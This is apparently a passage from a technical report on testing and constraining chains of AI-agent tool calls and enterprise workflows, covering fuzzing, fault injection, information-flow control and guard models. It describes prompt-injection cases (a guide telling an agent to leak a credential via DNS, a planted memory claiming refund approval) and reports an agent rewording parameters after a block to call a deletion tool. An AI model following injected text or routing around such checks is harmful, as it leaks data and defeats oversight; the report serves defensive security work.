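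One flagged action was a routine transfer of a campaign draft to an outside marketing platform, but the draft contained internal pricing information added at an earlier step. Cong and colleagues replayed each flagged action in a sandbox and counted it only if fixed rules confirmed a violation, so the 61 per cent doesn't depend only on a language model's assessment.

Cong and colleagues measure the share of risky workflows in which a violation remains, so the 61 per cent figure is not the share of all the retailer's campaigns that leaked something. They also count actions that hadn't yet caused harm, such as an unsent draft containing restricted information. Some of the gap between 8 and 61 per cent may therefore be mistakes that a person would have caught in time. The audit covered what the agent had done before each action, so it could have missed workflows that started afterwards.

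## Testing the whole chain before it runs

A test of a chain has to include the workflows that start after the agent has finished, so a company must first find them. It can then decide what the chain must never do, look for combinations that could break those rules, and run the chain where a failure can't hurt anyone.

### Mapping the chain

A chain map lists every change an agent can make, every automation that reacts to it, the identity each automation runs under and what it changes in turn. Most of this comes from configuration: the platform's list of workflows and triggers, each account's permissions, and the scheduled jobs that read the affected records. For the supplier chain, the entry for the bank-details field would list everything that can edit it (the mailbox agent, employees and bulk imports), the workflow that reacts to an edit and the nightly run that uses the edited details.

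*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) links an agent's tools using two rules that also work for a map like this. A direct link exists when one tool's output fits another's input, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool takes one. An indirect link exists when one tool saves something to a file or database that another can later read. Indirect links are easier to overlook because the two tools may run days apart.

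The map should also record when each automation runs. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) explains that a ServiceNow rule can run before a record is saved, after it is saved, or in the background. A rule can also run when someone opens a record to view it, so a map that covers only edits would be incomplete.

Comparing the configuration with logs of past runs shows which of the possible links have actually run. If a link appears in the configuration but never in the logs, there is no record of it working. If the database's audit log contains a change that nothing on the map could have caused, the map is missing an automation, and finding it is probably more urgent than testing the unlogged link.

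Engineers can also edit one field in a test copy and compare the database before and after. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) turns this into a benchmark on a live ServiceNow system with 25 hidden rules in four chains. An agent has to work out the rules by changing records and seeing what else changes. Every run starts from the same records, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

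Even under those conditions, one probe per field isn't enough. In the asset example from World of Workflows, a user's clearance falls only when they have more than three assets, so a tester who assigned an asset to a user with none wouldn't see it fall. The benchmark also has four versions of its rules, to test whether agents can keep their knowledge current as a system changes, and a company needs to keep its map current in the same way.

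The map still won't show automations inside other companies' systems or links that an agent creates while running. The company can at least mark the points where data or instructions leave the part of the chain it can see.

### Deriving rules for the whole chain

The company also needs chain-level rules, because a map doesn't show which paths are harmful and which are useful. Safety engineers in aviation and autonomous driving derive such rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They look for hazards in the interactions between parts of a system, including people, without assuming that a part has to fail first, so the method suits second-order failures, where every part works.

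*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents' tools. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and has tools for listing events, updating them and sending email. The user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, but the email reveals details of the appointment. Nobody attacks the agent, and it uses each tool for its normal purpose.

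The analysis works backwards from what people could lose:

1. List the people affected, here the user and the other attendees.
2. List what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the attendees value hearing about changes in time.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Identify what the system could do to cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
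5. Decide which losses are serious enough to address, and write a requirement for each.

For the calendar agent, this gives two requirements. Its emails may contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and it must promptly tell all attendees about every change. Doshi and colleagues make both precise enough for software to check. They restate the privacy requirement as a rule about where data may go: no email may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. The notification rule is about order, and requires one email to every attendee directly after each update.

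Considering what several people could lose prevents rules that protect only one of them. An agent that never sent email would satisfy the privacy rule but break the notification rule. In the supplier chain, the company could lose money to a fraudster, but an honest supplier that changes banks would go unpaid if its invoices stayed on hold forever. The hold on changed accounts therefore needs a second rule, such as requiring an employee to deal with every held invoice within five working days.

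STPA can find only the hazards its participants can think of, so it helps to draw the map first. A hidden workflow can also make a precise rule wrong. For example, if the calendar service already emails attendees after each update, an agent that follows the notification rule will send everyone a second message.

Doshi and colleagues focus on agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. They offer the calendar example as a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that STPA finds more hazards than an experienced engineer would.

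### Checking combinations without running them

Once a company has a map and a list of forbidden outcomes, software can check whether the chain could reach any of those outcomes. Spera's closure, the set of everything a system can reach from its starting capabilities, is quick to compute. The algorithm for computing it tracks how many conditions each rule still lacks. When the system gains a capability, the algorithm lowers the count for every rule that needs it. When a rule's count reaches zero, its results are added to the system's capabilities.

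The algorithm processes each capability once and lowers each counter at most k times, where k is the largest number of conditions in any rule. With n capabilities and m rules, the work is proportional to n + mk. A company with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three conditions would need about 16,000 basic steps (1,000 + 5,000 × 3), which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, also shows how to check a proposed new rule. If the system can't meet the rule's conditions, the closure stays the same. Otherwise the company recomputes it, which is fast enough to do whenever an administrator wants to add a workflow.

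Checking one set of capabilities takes little work, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with set size. The 651 ClawHub skills that passed individual inspection form 211,575 pairs, 45,770,725 triples and about 7.4 billion groups of four.

A company rarely needs to check all of these, because it only has to check the set it installs. The checker built by Wang and colleagues adds up the capabilities of all the installed skills and compares the total with the forbidden combinations, which took less than a millisecond per installation. A second mode reports which pairs of skills are responsible, so a person can judge whether the danger is real.

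Wang and colleagues leave checking triples of skills to future work, but with their ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, checking triples would find no danger that checking single skills and pairs would miss. Each of their three-capability combinations contains a forbidden combination of two. For example, downloading, saving and running a program includes saving and running, which is already on the list. Those two capabilities come from either one skill or two, so every dangerous set contains a dangerous skill or pair. Triples need checking when three parts are harmful together but no two of them are, as with the jobs that archive, delete and purge files.

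The result also depends on the capability labels, because the check may pass a dangerous set of skills if a label is missing. Wang and colleagues compared their program's labels with a language model's on 50 skills. Agreement was moderate on whether a skill could send data over the network (a kappa of 0.50), but barely better than chance on whether it could read files (0.03).

Closure also ignores the order of events. Doshi and colleagues address this with Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Its analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the privacy rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that put private data in an external email. With the rules in force it found none, and the agent could still create a meeting, move it and tell the attendees. But the analyser can't find a leak that needs more steps than the chosen limit. It also examines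 a description of the tools, which may differ from how they behave.

### Running the chain in a closed copy

An end-to-end test runs the real workflows in a copy of the company's systems that can't reach the outside world. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, leaves every trigger switched on and waits for the chain to finish. The tester then examines what changed in the systems, because the agent's tool calls wouldn't show changes made by hidden workflows.

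In World of Workflows, Gupta and colleagues score each run with two numbers based on the database's final state. G is 1 if the agent reached its goal, and V is 1 if the run broke any constraint. The run succeeds only if G × (1 − V) equals 1. Experts wrote the constraints, such as a maximum of three active incidents per user. A company could calculate V from its own rules for the whole chain. For the supplier chain, it would check that no money went to an unconfirmed account, whichever steps sent it.

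A tester can't always tell when the chain has reached its final state, because background rules may still be running after the agent receives its confirmation, and the nightly payment run may be hours away. The tester should wait until no jobs remain in the queue, then move the copy's clock past the next scheduled run. The final state can also hide harm from a change that a later step reversed. If one workflow makes a file public and another makes it private ten minutes later, the file looks untouched at the end. A log of all completed and attempted transfers out of the system would help catch such cases.

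Each test also needs a clean start. Gupta and colleagues wrote routines that find and delete the data from each task so they could repeat their experiments. Restoring a complete snapshot is more reliable for a company that doesn't know all of its workflows, because a clean-up routine can miss a side effect, such as a clearance level that an earlier test lowered.

The test copy has to produce the same kinds of side effects as the real chain without letting them reach anything outside the test. Developers often replace services with stubs, small programs that return a fixed answer. If a stub for the accounting software only returned "saved", the test would never start the workflow that releases invoices. A stub for the bank that always returned "paid" would hide a double payment.

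Substitutes work better when they are used only at the edge of the system and keep records. A substitute bank with its own ledger would show that it had paid an invoice twice. It could still differ from the real bank, for instance in how long it stores idempotency keys, so engineers need to check those details separately.

A realistic copy that isn't properly isolated can cause damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations. The PocketOS agent was also working in a test environment when it found a token for the live system. A copy therefore needs its own credentials, and something outside the machine that runs the agent should block its connections. Wang and colleagues require this for their test program because it lets models issue commands to download and run software. They describe the program's built-in network check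 as "a best-effort tripwire, not a boundary".

### Searching for unsafe paths automatically

An end-to-end test covers only the situations someone thought to set up. Fuzzing tests more of them by automatically generating large numbers of inputs, and ChainFuzzer applies it to chains of tools in three stages.

ChainFuzzer first reads each tool's source code to find tools whose inputs can influence a high-impact operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It ignores a tool that always runs the same command. It then works backwards to find other tools that could supply those inputs, directly or indirectly. Many of the resulting chains are technically possible but make no sense as a task, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index, so a language model filters them out.

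ChainFuzzer next tries to get the agent to follow each chain. A language model writes a step-by-step request, and ChainFuzzer compares the agent's calls with the intended ones. If the agent fails because a file doesn't exist, for example, the model revises the request so that an earlier step creates the file. ChainFuzzer accepts a request once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row.

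Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts test data and looks for evidence that the data influenced the high-impact operation. It tries several versions of the data because the agent's model may refuse one, and a refusal would hide a weakness in the tools.

Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications:

| What ChainFuzzer examined or found | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Tools | 998 |
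| Tools whose inputs could influence a high-impact operation | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Requests that reliably produced their chain | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities that needed more than one tool | 302 |

The search found vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications and took 68 hours, or about 3.4 hours per application. When Wu and colleagues turned off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number that needed just one tool. Testing the tools separately would therefore have missed about 83 per cent of what the full search found.

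The requests spelled out the steps, so these numbers measure what the agents were able to do rather than how they would behave in ordinary use. In 225 of the 365 cases, the test data came from the user. Those cases reveal a serious weakness in a hosted service with untrusted users, but a much less serious one when people run an agent on their own computer and ask it to execute their own code. In the other 140 cases, the data came from outside content such as web pages or files, which is closer to the fraudulent email in the supplier chain.

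Wu and colleagues checked a sample of 200 chains that ChainFuzzer reported and found that every link was correct in 91.5 per cent of them. That figure doesn't account for real chains that ChainFuzzer missed. Its list of high-impact operations covers only technical ones, so ChainFuzzer would miss a tool that pays an invoice through an approved interface. A company could add payments to the list, but it would also have to write a test for whether the money went to a confirmed account. ChainFuzzer also needs source code, which the company may not have for workflows built into a commercial platform.

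Wu and colleagues also retested 100 of the confirmed vulnerabilities. A single version of the test data triggered them in 18.2 per cent of trials, while varied versions triggered them in 88.6 per cent. One refusal by the model is therefore weak evidence that a path is safe.

### Injecting delays, duplicates and outages

The failures of payment retries and the AWS Enactors depended on timing, so a chain may pass every test until a reply arrives late. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for testers to wait for them in a live system. Fault injection causes them deliberately. In a closed copy of the supplier chain, a tester could:

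- delay the notice of a changed account until the payment run has started.
- deliver the same supplier email twice.
- reorder two changes so that the older one arrives last.
- give the payment run yesterday's copy of the supplier record.
- switch off the service that stores confirmations while everything else keeps working.

Engineers sometimes inject faults into live systems, a practice called chaos engineering that grew out of work at Netflix. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating agents. For payments, the obvious place to inject faults is a closed copy of the system.

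Some faults produce no error message. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests seven kinds of detectable fault, including timeouts and partial responses, but also silently replaces some correct results with plausible wrong ones. The units error in Snyk's example of the shrinking servers was one of these silent faults. The benchmark sets the probability of a detectable fault separately for each step, so longer chains tend to have more of them.

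In the single-author preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The most complete design gave each action a permanent identifier, recorded the action before sending it and, after a fault, checked the receiving system to find out what had happened. Three simpler designs had no protection against repeated actions. Xu counted the effects using a separate record kept at the receiving system, so the software under test couldn't affect the count.

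When a reply was lost or late, each simpler design repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full design never did. The simpler designs repeated every new alert and every ticket update but never repeated a change to a case's status. The receiving system accepted a status change only if the case still had the expected earlier status, so it rejected the second attempt. A version number on a record gives similar protection.

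Xu also tried the full design without the step that queries the receiving system about what happened. This version still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials on the Linux machine the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. A test that only counted duplicates would pass this version, so a tester should compare what the receiving system did with what the company's own records show.

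A tester also has to confirm that the fault occurred, because otherwise the system could appear to have survived a fault that never happened. In Xu's original experiment, 500 trials per machine were supposed to lose or delay a reply, but Xu couldn't confirm from the logs that they had. Xu classed those trials as unknown and ran a new set that included this check. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks each injected fault in the record of the affected step.

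Safeguards can fail too. Xu's full design did not mark an action as complete without a saved record of the evidence. When Xu deliberately caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The full design also ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest design.

Xu replayed recorded model responses, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would react to a fault, such as whether it would retry with a new identifier. A test of this would have to keep the agent running while the faults occur.

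*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes software that injects errors, delays and dropped messages between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. The mix of faults is based on public incident reports from GitHub. Because people report some faults more often than others, the paper recommends the software for stress tests but not for certifying that a system is safe.

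### Five tests for the supplier payments

The following tests run on a closed copy of the supplier chain, with a substitute bank that has its own ledger. The $20,000 daily limit and the hold on changed accounts are in place. Every invoice is for $4,800, and each test ends after the nightly run.

| Test | Required final state | Failure it would expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Changed account.** An email changes the bank details of a supplier with forty approved invoices. | The new account has received nothing, and an employee has a request to confirm it. | An unverified email can redirect payments through the workflows in between. |
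| **Bulk import.** An import changes the same details through an identity that skips automations. | The new account has received nothing, and an employee has a request to confirm it. | The hold depends on a workflow that some identities bypass. |
| **Second change.** An employee confirms the new account, then another email replaces it. Notice of the replacement arrives after the payment run has started. | The replacement account has received nothing. | The run uses an old confirmation or an out-of-date record. |
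| **Forty at once.** Two copies of the payment run start together, with forty invoices from a supplier whose details haven't changed. | The bank has paid exactly four invoices, and 36 are waiting for a person. | Small payments add up past the limit because both copies check the total before either updates it. |
| **Lost replies.** The bank pays four invoices from an unchanged supplier, but two of its replies get lost and the run restarts. | The bank's ledger shows one payment per invoice, and the company's records agree. | A retry pays twice, or the company can't tell what it has paid. |

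A payment run that never paid anyone would pass the three tests about changed accounts but fail the other two. The company could also repeat the changed-account test with the confirmation service switched off, to check that the invoices stay on hold when no confirmation arrives.

A pass is convincing only if the test can fail, so the company should turn off the hold and repeat the changed-account test. The test should now show payments to the new account. If it still passes, something else is stopping the payments, or the test isn't running the chain at all.

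The hold should work whatever the agent does, so a tester can check it by editing the supplier record directly. Ordinary software usually gives the same result each time under the same conditions, so this test takes only a few runs. Testing how the agent handles emails takes many more runs, because it may respond differently to the same message.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company runs the whole chain 300 times and sees no failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is about 4.9 per cent. A higher failure rate would make 300 clean runs even less likely, so the result puts an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

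| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

Completing 300 runs without a failure can't establish that a chain's true failure rate is zero. A chain that fails on average once in every 200 runs still has a 22 per cent chance of doing so. A company might tolerate 100 failures in 10,000 runs from an agent that drafts meeting notes, but not from a chain that can send $192,000 to a fraudster in one night.

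Gathering stronger evidence this way is slow. At five minutes per run, 30,000 runs would take one copy of the system about 104 days. For rare but serious failures, it is usually more practical to have ordinary software enforce the important rule and to test that software directly.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs use 12 different emails, each repeated 25 times. If the chain always responds to a given email in the same way, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 12, and the upper bound is about 22 per cent.

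Xu gives a similar warning about the fault experiment, in which each machine's 7,513 trials reused only 24 cases. For the lost and delayed replies, Xu compared the designs trial by trial. If the safeguards had made no difference, the probability of a result at least as extreme would have been about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. When Xu compared the 12 underlying cases instead, as an illustration, the probability was about 0.008, or roughly 0.1 after allowing for the number of comparisons. The safeguards may work very well, but the evidence is much weaker than the same number of independent trials would provide.

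Even if the runs are independent, the bound applies only to the conditions tested. Runs on a quiet afternoon are little guide to the end of the month, when several agents may compete for the same database. The bound also depends on the test emails being a fair sample of real ones, but a fraudster can keep trying different emails until one works and then use it on other suppliers.

A clean result can also go out of date in a day if someone adds a new workflow on the bank-details field, because that creates an untested chain. The company should rerun the five payment tests whenever someone changes a workflow or a permission. If it replaces the agent's model, it should also repeat the longer series, because the earlier runs measured how a different model handled the emails.

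## Limits enforced while the chain runs

Tests can't cover every path, because an agent chooses its tools as it works and a company's workflows keep changing. Limits that software enforces during every run also cover untested paths, provided those paths go through a point where the software can intervene.

Jing and colleagues ask for enough separation between planning and action that something can check, delay or block an unsafe decision before it has side effects. Three designs from 2026 attempt this with information-flow control, which tracks where data comes from and restricts where it may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this approach with ordinary access control, which only decides whether an agent may use a resource.

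### A budget for every value

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a confidential salary spreadsheet, fetches public pay figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every call, but the email contains salary data that should have stayed inside the company.

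ChainCaps gives every value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination can be as narrow as one folder or one web address. When a tool t combines the values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, the budget of the result is:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's output may have, and the symbol ∩ means that only destinations present in every set survive. For the salary summary, this gives:

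| Value | May go to the user's screen | May go out by email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No |
| Public pay figures | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | No |

The agent can show the summary to the user but can't email it. Translating or reformatting the summary doesn't lift this restriction, because each step can only keep or remove permitted destinations. Jiang and colleagues prove that if ChainCaps allows a transfer without a special release, every source that contributed to the transferred data was already permitted to go to that destination.

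The proof depends on knowing which sources contributed, but nobody can tell which parts of its context a language model used to write a sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context and shrinks it with every value the agent reads. After opening the salary file, the agent can't email anyone outside, even about something unrelated to the file.

The same mechanism could keep text from incoming emails out of the live bank-details field in the supplier chain.

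ChainCaps runs as a proxy, a program that relays each call between the agent and its tools. Jiang and colleagues tested it on five models with 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, three times each. The attacks succeeded in 25 to 68 per cent of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0 to 4.8 per cent with it. Agents using ChainCaps still completed 96 to 100 per cent of the legitimate tasks. The median delay was 0.13 milliseconds per call.

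The result for legitimate work comes from only 26 tasks, so even a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. Running the same task three times does little to reduce that uncertainty. On a harder set of legitimate scenarios, the false alarm rate was 45 per cent.

ChainCaps also needs a manifest for each tool, a description of what the tool reads, where it can send data and how far its output may travel. Its results depended heavily on who wrote the manifests:

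| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages of attacks blocked could come from a test of as few as 11 attacks, so the exact values may not mean much. The difference between 27 and 91 per cent is still large, and a checklist achieves most of that improvement with little effort. Poor manifests also stopped half of the legitimate work, so a careless manifest can both let attacks through and block work that should be allowed.

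### One policy for the whole session

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which applies policies to tools instead of values. An agent's session can't begin until the Compositor has merged the policies of all the tools the agent plans to use. Each tool's policy specifies the most sensitive data the tool handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether it sends data outside the company, which parts of the network it may run in and how long a session may last. The merged policy uses the strictest setting for each.

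Merging all the policies at once can reveal a conflict that checking the tools in pairs would miss. For example, one tool might be allowed to run only in network zones A and B, another only in B and C, and a third only in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone is allowed for all three, so the Compositor rejects the set.

The Compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles, so a database tool rated Confidential can't work with a planning tool rated Internal, even if nothing leaves the company. In taint mode the two tools can work together, but the whole session counts as Confidential, and no tool that sends data outside may take part.

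Schneider and colleagues built a sample catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies and checked every combination:

| Combinations of policies | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 groups of three | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages describe the catalogue and would change if more of its tools had the same rating. They don't show how many real tasks the Compositor would stop. In both modes, though, the email tool is incompatible with every other policy, so an agent could never look something up, even on a public website, and email the answer.

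A second stage tracks the data the agent actually accesses. The session's sensitivity can only rise, and if the agent then tries to send data out in violation of policy, the Compositor blocks the call and ends the session. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with three walkthroughs. In one, an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue and posts a summary to Slack without being blocked. In the other two, an agent reads salary data or a restricted legal memo, and the Compositor stops it from sending anything out.

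The Compositor's rules would have prevented all of these sessions from starting. The sample catalogue rates the document reader and the database tool Confidential regardless of what they read, and both modes prohibit combining a Confidential tool with one that sends data outside. The runtime stage could distinguish a public document from a secret one, but these sessions would never reach it. A company that wanted the harmless Slack summary would need a separate tool that can read only public documents.

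Schneider and colleagues also suggest splitting long chains into shorter ones, each with its own policy. This is safe only if the sensitivity of the data carries over from each chain to the next. The Compositor can start a session at a higher sensitivity level, but it defaults to Public if nobody sets a level. An agent might therefore save a salary summary in one session and send it out in the next, unless the new file has its own label.

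### Grants and the origin of data

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks both who authorised an action and where the data in it came from. An agent may have permission to read a file but not to publish its contents. In the paper's opening example, a maintenance guide contains an instruction for an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record. The value is a server's credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it.

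AGATE keeps a ledger of authorisation grants outside the agent's conversation. A grant comes from the operator's settings or from an approval recorded by the software that runs the agent, never from text the agent has read. An approval covers one exact set of parameters, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

In one test, a planted memory file contained a claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator had not allowed any tools, AGATE blocked the refund call because the ledger contained no such approval. If the operator had allowed the refund tool in general, AGATE would have had to rely on its data check.

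That check records short fragments of what the agent reads and looks for them in what the agent sends. It can detect the credential in the DNS update even though the maintenance guide gives the credential a harmless name. But it can miss the same information if the wording changes. In a mailbox test, AGATE blocked a call because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the parameters and called the simulated permanent-deletion tool.

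AGATE also produced eight refusals across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues attribute five to legitimate reuse of a file's contents and two to mistaken matches on file names. The remaining refusal correctly applied the configured rule. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed, and an agent can sometimes finish a task after a refusal.

A grant can limit the size of each payment and the total. For the supplier payments, a company could issue a grant with limits of $4,800 per call and $20,000 overall. AGATE deducts the amount before it sends the call, so a payment that times out still counts against the total, which may delay a later payment. As with AP2's mandates, however, each total covers only one grant. The check on recipients is also incomplete for grants set by the operator, because AGATE may accept a request that names several recipients if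 one of them matches.

### What the designs rely on and miss

| Design | What has to be right | What it can miss | Effect on legitimate work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChainCaps | Tool manifests | Scripts that run later, data passed between shell commands | 0 to 4% of ordinary tasks not completed; 45% false alarms on harder scenarios |
| Compositor | Ratings of tools and data | Mislabelled data, information carried into a new session | Not measured on tasks |
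| AGATE | Operator's settings, genuine approval records | Reworded data, effects that appear late | Refusals in 6 of 11 scenarios |

The last column can't be used to rank the designs, because each group chose its own tasks. ChainCaps has the best evidence that it stops attacks. The evaluation of AGATE reports refusals more openly, but it doesn't compare the same system with its checks on and off, so the benefit is hard to estimate. However, AGATE's records of repeated requests and used grants address problems that ChainCaps doesn't, such as forty payments that are acceptable individually but not together.

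All three act on the agent's own calls. In the supplier chain, the accounting software releases the invoices internally, so no call for that step reaches a proxy. ChainCaps could still help if the manifest for the record editor listed releasing invoices among its effects, but whoever wrote the manifest would have to know about the workflow. When the second agent reads the account number from the accounting software, ChainCaps gives the number the budget for that software's data, so the budget from the original email is lost. In a test of AGATE's event collection, an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished left no record.

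Information can also leak without anyone copying it. Suppose an agent posts a public update every Friday unless it finds a serious problem in a confidential report. Outsiders can learn something about the report from a missing update, and a check on outgoing messages can't block a message that the agent doesn't send. Jiang and colleagues exclude these leaks, called implicit flows, from their guarantee.

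### When labels spread to everything

Restrictions that can only tighten may eventually stop an agent from doing anything useful. Security researchers call this label creep. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's files are confidential, and an agent may not send anything outside after reading one. If it picks files independently, it has a 36 per cent chance of still being allowed to send after 20 reads (0.95 to the power of 20), but only about 8 per cent after 50.

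*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied label creep in simulated systems that varied in size, connections and tool arrangement. Some features of the connections correlated very strongly with the loss of useful work (up to 0.96 in absolute value), so better design should help. But no design removed the problem, and the paper concludes that systems also need a controlled way to lift restrictions. The loss was calculated by applying a formula to the simulation, so the results can't predict how many tasks a company would lose.

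Lifting a secrecy restriction is called declassification. ChainCaps declassifies data with a signed token that works once, for one request and one history of the data. The equivalent for untrusted data is endorsement, which lets a system trust a particular value for a particular purpose. The phone call to the supplier endorses one account number.

If a person must approve every release of protected records, this has the same weaknesses as other approval prompts. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives some of these decisions to a language model, which compares the outgoing text with the protected records before the text can go to an unknown recipient. A model can recognise a paraphrase that simple matching would miss, but it can also make mistakes, and a wrong release defeats the restrictions on every earlier step. It is safer to use fixed rules for known recipients and leave only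 the uncertain cases to the model.

Narrower tools avoid some releases. If executives need only the average salary by department, the salary system can calculate it without giving the agent the individual rows. The average then enters ChainCaps as a new source with its own budget. The tool's designer has in effect approved one kind of release in advance, and has to handle cases such as departments with a single employee, where the average is that person's salary.

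Splitting the work into separate sessions also helps. If the agent reads its 50 files in five sessions of ten, each session has about a 60 per cent chance of staying free of confidential data. In ChainCaps, resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced false alarms on the harder scenarios from 45 to 20 per cent.

The separation fails if the agent carries text from one session into another without the text's restriction. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) handles this by having a sub-agent read the untrusted material and return a sealed result. The main agent can pass the result on but can't open it without accepting the same restrictions. The sub-agent can still use tools, within the limits that apply once it has read the material. *APPA* (2026) keeps a separate label for each branch of a task but shares the record of completed actions between branches, so a rule such as "never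 send before review" can still apply to the whole task.

These replies answer much of the objection for narrow, repetitive work, where a company can predict which data each task needs. They are less convincing for a general assistant that reads data from across the company and writes to people outside it, because nearly every useful result would need a release.

### A guard model as a cheaper check

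A company could avoid most of the labelling by using a second language model to check each call. The guard in ToolSafe reads the agent's earlier actions and results, and needs no manifests. Mou and colleagues give detailed results for three sets of recorded agent runs, which makes the guard's errors easier to assess.

On runs from AgentDojo, which tests how agents handle attacks in the text they read, the guard caught 89.5 per cent of unsafe calls. It also flagged about 7 per cent of safe calls, a figure calculated from its accuracy and the number of safe and unsafe calls. The false-alarm rate was about 4 per cent on another set and 46 per cent on a set built around harmful user requests.

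Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them are unsafe. At the AgentDojo rates, the guard would catch about nine and raise roughly 740 false alarms, so about one alarm in 80 would be real. If errors were independent, a chain of 20 safe calls would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 67 per cent chance that the guard would miss at least one.

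The guard can rate a call "controversial" instead of plainly unsafe. If a company ignored the "controversial" ratings, false alarms on AgentDojo would fall below 1 per cent, but the guard would catch only 53 per cent of the unsafe calls.

False alarms matter less if they don't end the task. Mou and colleagues compared stopping the agent with sending it the guard's explanation and letting it choose another action. For an agent running on GPT-4o, the AgentDojo results were:

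| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the agent | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Send feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The version that stopped the agent also had a separate input filter, so the feedback may not account for the whole difference. The result still strongly supports letting an agent recover. It also suggests that refusals in the other designs could include an explanation of the violated rule, although an agent that learns why a call failed may find a way around the rule.

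The guard takes less work to set up than ChainCaps but runs more slowly, at 1.36 seconds per check. A chain of 20 calls would spend about 27 seconds on checks, compared with less than 3 milliseconds at ChainCaps's median. The guard also reads the same hostile text as the agent, which could mislead it, while an intersection of budgets gives the same result whatever the text contains. A guard is a sensible extra check on actions that no rule covers, but its measured error rates are too high for it to be the only check before a payment goes to a changed bank account.

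### Caps, circuit breakers and delays

Some limits work without tracking data or judging what an action means. A company can cap a chain's depth, number of runs, duration or spending, and the cap will hold even if nobody foresaw the cause of the failure. It will also stop a loop whose reproduction number is above 1. Each run has to pass the chain's identifier to whatever it starts, so that one counter covers the whole chain. If a hidden workflow drops the identifier, the company can count by something the runs still share, such as the customer record or the destination account.

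Normal use is a good guide for setting caps on low-stakes actions. If 999 of 1,000 ordinary chains finish within 12 runs, a cap of 30 runs would rarely interrupt real work. A spending cap should depend on the loss the company can afford, even if that means a person has to approve some ordinary payments.

A circuit breaker counts failures or unusual events across many chains and blocks further calls when the count passes a threshold. After a pause, it lets one trial call through and resumes normal service only if that call succeeds. For example, a company that normally changes two suppliers' bank details a day could have a breaker that halts payments to changed accounts after ten changes in an hour. A person should then decide whether to resume payments, because a trial payment to a fraudster's account would also succeed.

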